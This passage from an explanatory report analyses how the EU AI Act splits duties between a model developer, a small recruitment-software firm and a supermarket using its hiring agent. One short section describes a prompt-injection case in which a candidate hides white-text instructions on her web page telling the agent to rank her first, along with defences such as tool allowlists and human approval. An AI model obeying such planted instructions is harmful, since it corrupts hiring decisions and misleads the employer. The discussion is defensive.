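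| Tests of capabilities and refusals before and after fine-tuning | Whether the change was significant despite low computing power |
| The decision on provider status, with its reasons, date and the person responsible | That the firm considered the question before release |

The firm should make its first estimate before training starts and update it whenever it extends a run. It should also give its customers a summary of the model's history, because the next firm to fine-tune the model will need those figures for its own estimate.

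## A company that builds a product on another company's model

Many companies never train or fine-tune a model. They send requests to another company's model and build software around the answers.

A hypothetical firm in Ghent with 40 employees has built a new recruitment agent on a large American developer's model, which it reaches through an API. The agent reads job applications, looks up candidates' published work on the web, ranks the candidates and writes to them to arrange interviews. A Belgian supermarket chain uses it to hire shop managers.

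The developer is the model's provider, and the firm is a downstream provider. The supermarket is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

### What each company has to do

Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, so the firm is the provider of a high-risk system. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks, and an agent that just booked interview times might qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking candidates by their CVs is profiling.

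| Company | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Give the firm documentation on the model, besides its other duties as a provider | Already enforceable for models released since August 2025 |
| Software firm | Make sure candidates know that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Software firm | Manage risks, test the product, build in logs and human oversight, write instructions, assess conformity and register the system | 2 December 2027 |
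| Supermarket | Follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the agent, tell candidates about it, and keep its logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains this division with four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The developer should deal with what the model learned in training, because nobody else can change it. The firm should test how the model handles job applications, and the supermarket should check who actually gets an interview. All three profit from the product, so they should share the cost.

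The firm can assess its own product because the Act does not require an outside certifier for recruitment software. The Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets small companies use a simplified form for technical documentation. It also lets the firm and the supermarket process sensitive data, such as candidates' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

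The firm may have more time than the table suggests. If it puts the agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once it significantly changes the agent's design. But the developer decides when to retire the model. A replacement would probably rank candidates differently, so the firm should assume that switching models is a significant change.

### What the developer must tell the firm

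Article 53(1)(b) entitles the firm to documentation that gives it a good understanding of the model and lets it meet its own duties. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the entitlement covers companies that "intend to integrate" a model, so the firm can ask for the documentation before it commits to using the model.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform, and the types of system it can go into
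- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and methods of distribution
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model, such as instructions and tools
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it

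This list omits what a recruitment firm most needs to know, such as whether the model rates the same CV differently under a man's name and a woman's. The developer has to include its test results in the file for the authorities, but Annex XII does not require it to give them to the firm. Article 53 does not contain the words "foreseeable unintended outcomes", although Teichmann writes that it requires developers to document them. Such a requirement would help the firm. Without it, the firm would have to argue that it needs the test results to have a good understanding of the model's limitations.

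The developer can withhold trade secrets, so it may refuse to describe its training data in detail. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the result of a bias test, because a competitor could learn very little from it about how to train a model.

AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to giving downstream providers the relevant information. If a downstream provider needs more to understand the model or comply with the Act, Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to respond within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. Meta and xAI have not signed this chapter, so a firm building on one of their models would have to rely on the Act alone.

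### When the information is too thin

The firm can learn some of what it needs by testing. It could take 1,000 applications, make two versions of each that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and count how often the man's version ranks higher. If names made no difference, the result would be about 500, and chance would rarely move it by more than about 30. A result of 560 would be strong evidence of bias. Repeating the test without the firm's own instructions to the model would help show whether the bias comes from the model or from the product.

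With these results, the firm can ask the developer specific questions in writing, such as "Did you test this version for differences between male and female names in hiring tasks, and what did you find?" This is much harder to avoid than "Please send all information about bias", which the developer can easily answer with a brochure.

If the answer is still inadequate, the firm can complain to the AI Office through the channel for downstream providers, which the Commission opened on 31 July 2026. Article 89(2), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the complaint to name the developer's point of contact, describe the facts, cite the provisions concerned and explain why the firm alleges a breach. The firm should attach its questions, the developer's replies and its own test results. The firm gets a reference number, and the AI Office will tell it if the complaint is ineligible or outside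 the Office's remit.

The European Commission gives no deadline for deciding the complaint, so the firm could wait months while its product runs on a model it does not understand. A small firm should therefore build software that can switch to a second model.

### When a general tool becomes a high-risk system

Suppose the Ghent firm also sells an office assistant that summarises documents and drafts letters. This is not a high-risk product. One customer uploads 300 job applications and instructs the assistant to score them and reject everyone below six out of ten.

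Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, a company is treated as the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The company then takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation, though the staff using the system may not have heard of the Act.

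The firm is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it has to help the customer comply. Under Article 25(2), as amended by the Omnibus, the firm must supply sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the customer targeted access for testing.

The firm can avoid this duty if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a stricter approach to a related question in draft Commission guidelines of 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk from the start unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer does not help if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the firm's website showed the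 assistant sorting CVs, a ban in its terms of service would probably not be enough.

The exemption is also badly drafted. It states that "this paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph also provides that the original provider stops being the provider. Read literally, the exemption would leave a firm that forbids high-risk use as the provider of the customer's system, while a firm that allows it would be released. The legislators probably meant to remove only the duty to cooperate and hand over documents, because the end of the sentence mentions nothing else.

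### The written agreement

The recruitment agent was high-risk from the start, so the firm needs a written agreement with the developer. Article 25(4) requires one between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

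The article does not list what this includes, so the customer who misused the office assistant has a more detailed entitlement than the firm that built its agent properly. The firm can copy the list from Article 25(2) into its contract, and add some terms of its own:

- notice, for example 60 days, before the developer changes or retires the model
- access to a fixed version, so that its behaviour does not change between tests
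- the results of relevant bias tests
- a named contact and a deadline for answering questions after an incident

A firm of 40 people has little chance of negotiating all this with a company that has millions of customers. The developer may offer only its standard terms, which could make the firm responsible for every regulatory problem and limit the developer's liability to a few months of fees. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that American software companies have sometimes shifted risk onto users in this way, and that this weakens risk management when the users cannot control the software.

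Companies can agree by contract which of them pays the other, but they cannot transfer a duty under the Act. The Omnibus gives the firm some leverage by allowing fines for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). The ceiling is again €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but small and mid-sized companies face whichever is lower. If the firm's turnover is €8 million, its maximum fine is €240,000.

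It is less clear who would fine the developer. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on models, but Article 25 is not one of those rules, and the Commission limits its complaints channel to Articles 53 to 55. A national authority could therefore impose the fine, even though it cannot otherwise enforce the developer's duties as a model provider.

Open-weight models create another difficulty. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools from its requirement for a written agreement, but expressly does not exempt general-purpose models. A firm that downloads an open-weight general-purpose model for a high-risk product would therefore need an agreement with the developer, who may not know that the firm exists. Yet Article 53 exempts many of the same developers from giving downstream providers any documentation. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, and they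 should address this case.

### Who supervises the product

The amended Article 75 puts under the AI Office systems from the model's own provider, systems from other companies in the provider's corporate group, and systems in very large platforms. The Office's exclusive power over them took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

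| Recruitment product | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| The Ghent firm's agent on the American developer's model | National authority |
| The American developer's own recruitment agent | AI Office |
| A new agent that the firm develops after the developer buys the firm | AI Office |
| The firm's agent built into a very large platform, such as LinkedIn | AI Office |

In all four cases, a national authority supervises the supermarket, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. The firm's agent and the developer's rival product would have to meet the same rules under different supervisors, who might interpret them differently. If the firm fine-tuned the model heavily enough to become its provider, the AI Office would apparently also take over supervising the agent.

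In some sectors, such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, national authorities keep responsibility for systems even if one company made both the model and the system. A national authority that suspects a product under the AI Office's supervision breaks the rules can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months that it intends to use its powers, or explain why it will not.

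### One failure, two supervisors

In March 2028, the American developer updates the model the firm uses through an API but leaves the documentation unchanged. The new version treats career breaks as a sign of unreliability. The firm tested its agent thoroughly at launch but does not repeat the tests after updates. In April, a manager at the supermarket notices that only 7 of the 40 candidates on the latest shortlist are women, compared with 18 on the previous one.

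The supermarket stops using the agent and informs the firm and the national authority. The firm repeats its tests, finds the same pattern, and reports it to the authority as a serious incident, because systematic discrimination can breach EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The firm has up to 15 days to report. If the developer's model has systemic risk and the developer suspects that the model contributed, the developer must also report to the AI Office.

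The national authority can examine the agent's logs, but they do not show how the developer changed the model. If the authority cannot get this information from the developer, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it under Article 75(3). Within 30 days, the Office must supply the information it considers relevant. An equality body investigating the case can get the firm's documents through the national authority under the amended Article 77.

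Both companies may have broken the law. The firm failed to monitor its product, and the national authority could fine it for that. The developer failed to keep its documentation up to date, which is a matter for the Commission. The developer's outdated documentation does not excuse the firm's missing tests, or vice versa.

Each supervisor may wait for the other to establish the cause. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents complicate the division of responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office, which can delay intervention. In this case the national authority could act first, because it can order the firm to correct the agent without knowing exactly how the model came to penalise career breaks.

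### When the model and the product cause harm together

The career-break case has two fairly clear mistakes. Suppose instead that the model slightly prefers applications in polished business language, and the firm has instructed it to look for "people who fit our customers' culture". Each effect is small, but together they push immigrants down almost every list, even though the results of the developer's tests of the model and the firm's check of its own instructions both looked acceptable.

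*Regulating AI Agents* calls this fragmented responsibility the many-hands problem, and argues that rules based on disclosure by providers do not solve it. A developer cannot disclose a risk that appears only when somebody combines its model with particular instructions, tools and users. The article's example is a vending machine run by Anthropic's Claude model. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices. A supermarket should therefore not assume that an agent will work well for its shops just because it worked well for a bank.

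For unclear cases, Teichmann proposes asking who controls the relevant part of the technology and can fix it. This test works well for a fault in the training data or in the product's instructions, but less well when two companies each control part of the problem. Teichmann also claims that, under his principles, no company has duties beyond its control, but the Ghent firm must ensure that its agent is accurate and robust even though it cannot inspect the model inside it.

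A better rule would assign duties to the companies with the information and ability to act, and let a company that lacks information demand it from one that has it. The Act does this only in part, because Annex XII requires developers to share little information and the firm's complaint has no deadline. In the culture example, the firm should be responsible for finding the problem, since only the firm can test the complete product before sale. Once the firm has shown the developer the results, the developer should have to investigate the model's role in the problem.

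Even a complete test cannot show that a shortlist is correct, because experienced recruiters often choose different people. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Act's accuracy requirement suits image recognition much better than decisions with no single right answer. The firm should therefore measure several things, such as agreement with recruiters, differences between groups, and whether the agent gives the same ranking twice.

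### Tools that the agent uses

The agent also relies on a calendar service, a job board and web search. Article 25(4) requires written agreements with suppliers of tools for a high-risk system, unless the tools are public and open-source. The firm can easily arrange an agreement with the calendar company. But it cannot sign one with the owner of a candidate's personal website before the agent opens the site, and it is unclear whether a page the agent only reads counts as a service the product uses.

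A candidate might hide an instruction in white text on the page for the agent to put her at the top of the list. The developer can train the model to resist such instructions, and the firm can keep text from websites separate from its own commands. The supermarket can do little except notice a strange result. If the trick works, the firm is the most likely target of enforcement, because a high-risk system must withstand attacks.

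The firm should keep a list of tools the agent may use and block all others. It could let the agent read websites but require a person's approval before the agent sends messages or changes rankings based on what it reads. These limits make the agent slower and less impressive in a sales demonstration, but they let the firm explain to an authority what the agent was able to do.

### A developer that stays out of the EU

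Some developers outside the EU may try to avoid the AI Act's duties by forbidding use of their models in the EU. If the Ghent firm builds its agent on such a model anyway, someone is still responsible for the model under the Act.

If a model's developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including the use of its model in products for the EU market, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the company that brings a product built on the model into the EU as the model's provider. That company would then need a copyright policy and a summary of training data it has never seen. If the model poses systemic risk, the company would also have to carry out the full risk assessment, which a firm of 40 people could not realistically do.

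This rule prevents a gap in responsibility, but it puts the duties on the company least able to carry them out. In practice, it keeps such models out of EU products. That is defensible because the company can choose another model, and nobody could supervise a developer that has actually stayed out of the EU market.

Some licences are less clear. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the EU, but allow people in the EU to use products that contain them. An American software firm could therefore sell such a product to the supermarket. Because the terms expressly allow for European users, Meta would struggle to argue that it had clearly excluded the EU.

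### Who compensates a rejected candidate

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so a woman who lost a job because of the career-break fault would need another law to claim compensation. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped her. Teichmann explains that under it, a court could have presumed that a breach of the AI Act caused the harm, unless the company proved otherwise. He treats the proposal as pending in June 2026, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

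The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so the injured person could claim against the model's developer as well as the firm that built the product. A contract between the two companies cannot limit what they owe the injured person.

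But this directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or lost wages by themselves. It would help a patient harmed by a medical AI agent, but normally not the rejected candidate.

Her best claim is against the supermarket under equality law. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, such as the sudden fall in the number of women shortlisted, the supermarket has to prove that it did not discriminate. Data protection law may also help. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score, so the firm may be responsible for its rankings even when a supermarket manager formally decides.

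The supermarket can try to recover the money from the firm, and the firm from the developer. Suppose the claims come to €400,000 and the developer's terms limit its liability to a year's fees, which are €60,000. The firm could have to pay the remaining €340,000, even if the fault was mainly in the model. It should compare the liability limits in the two contracts before signing either, and check whether its insurance covers discrimination claims involving AI.

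### How ready such firms are

The official evidence on readiness comes mainly from the Omnibus's recitals. They say that the high-risk rules were delayed because standards and authorities were late, that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", and that the original duty to train staff in AI weighed particularly on smaller companies. These findings explain why firms might be unprepared, but they do not measure how many have tested their products or written the required documents.

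Companies can get help from the AI Act Service Desk and an online information platform, which the Commission opened in October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025). But the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring high-risk products after sale, only three months before the duties begin.

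The Ghent firm can start without it. Article 53(1)(b) is in force, so the firm can already ask for the model's documentation, and it can run its name test before every update. By early 2027 it should know which national authority supervises it and whether the developer will sign an agreement under Article 25(4). If the developer refuses, the firm still has most of a year to move the agent to another model.
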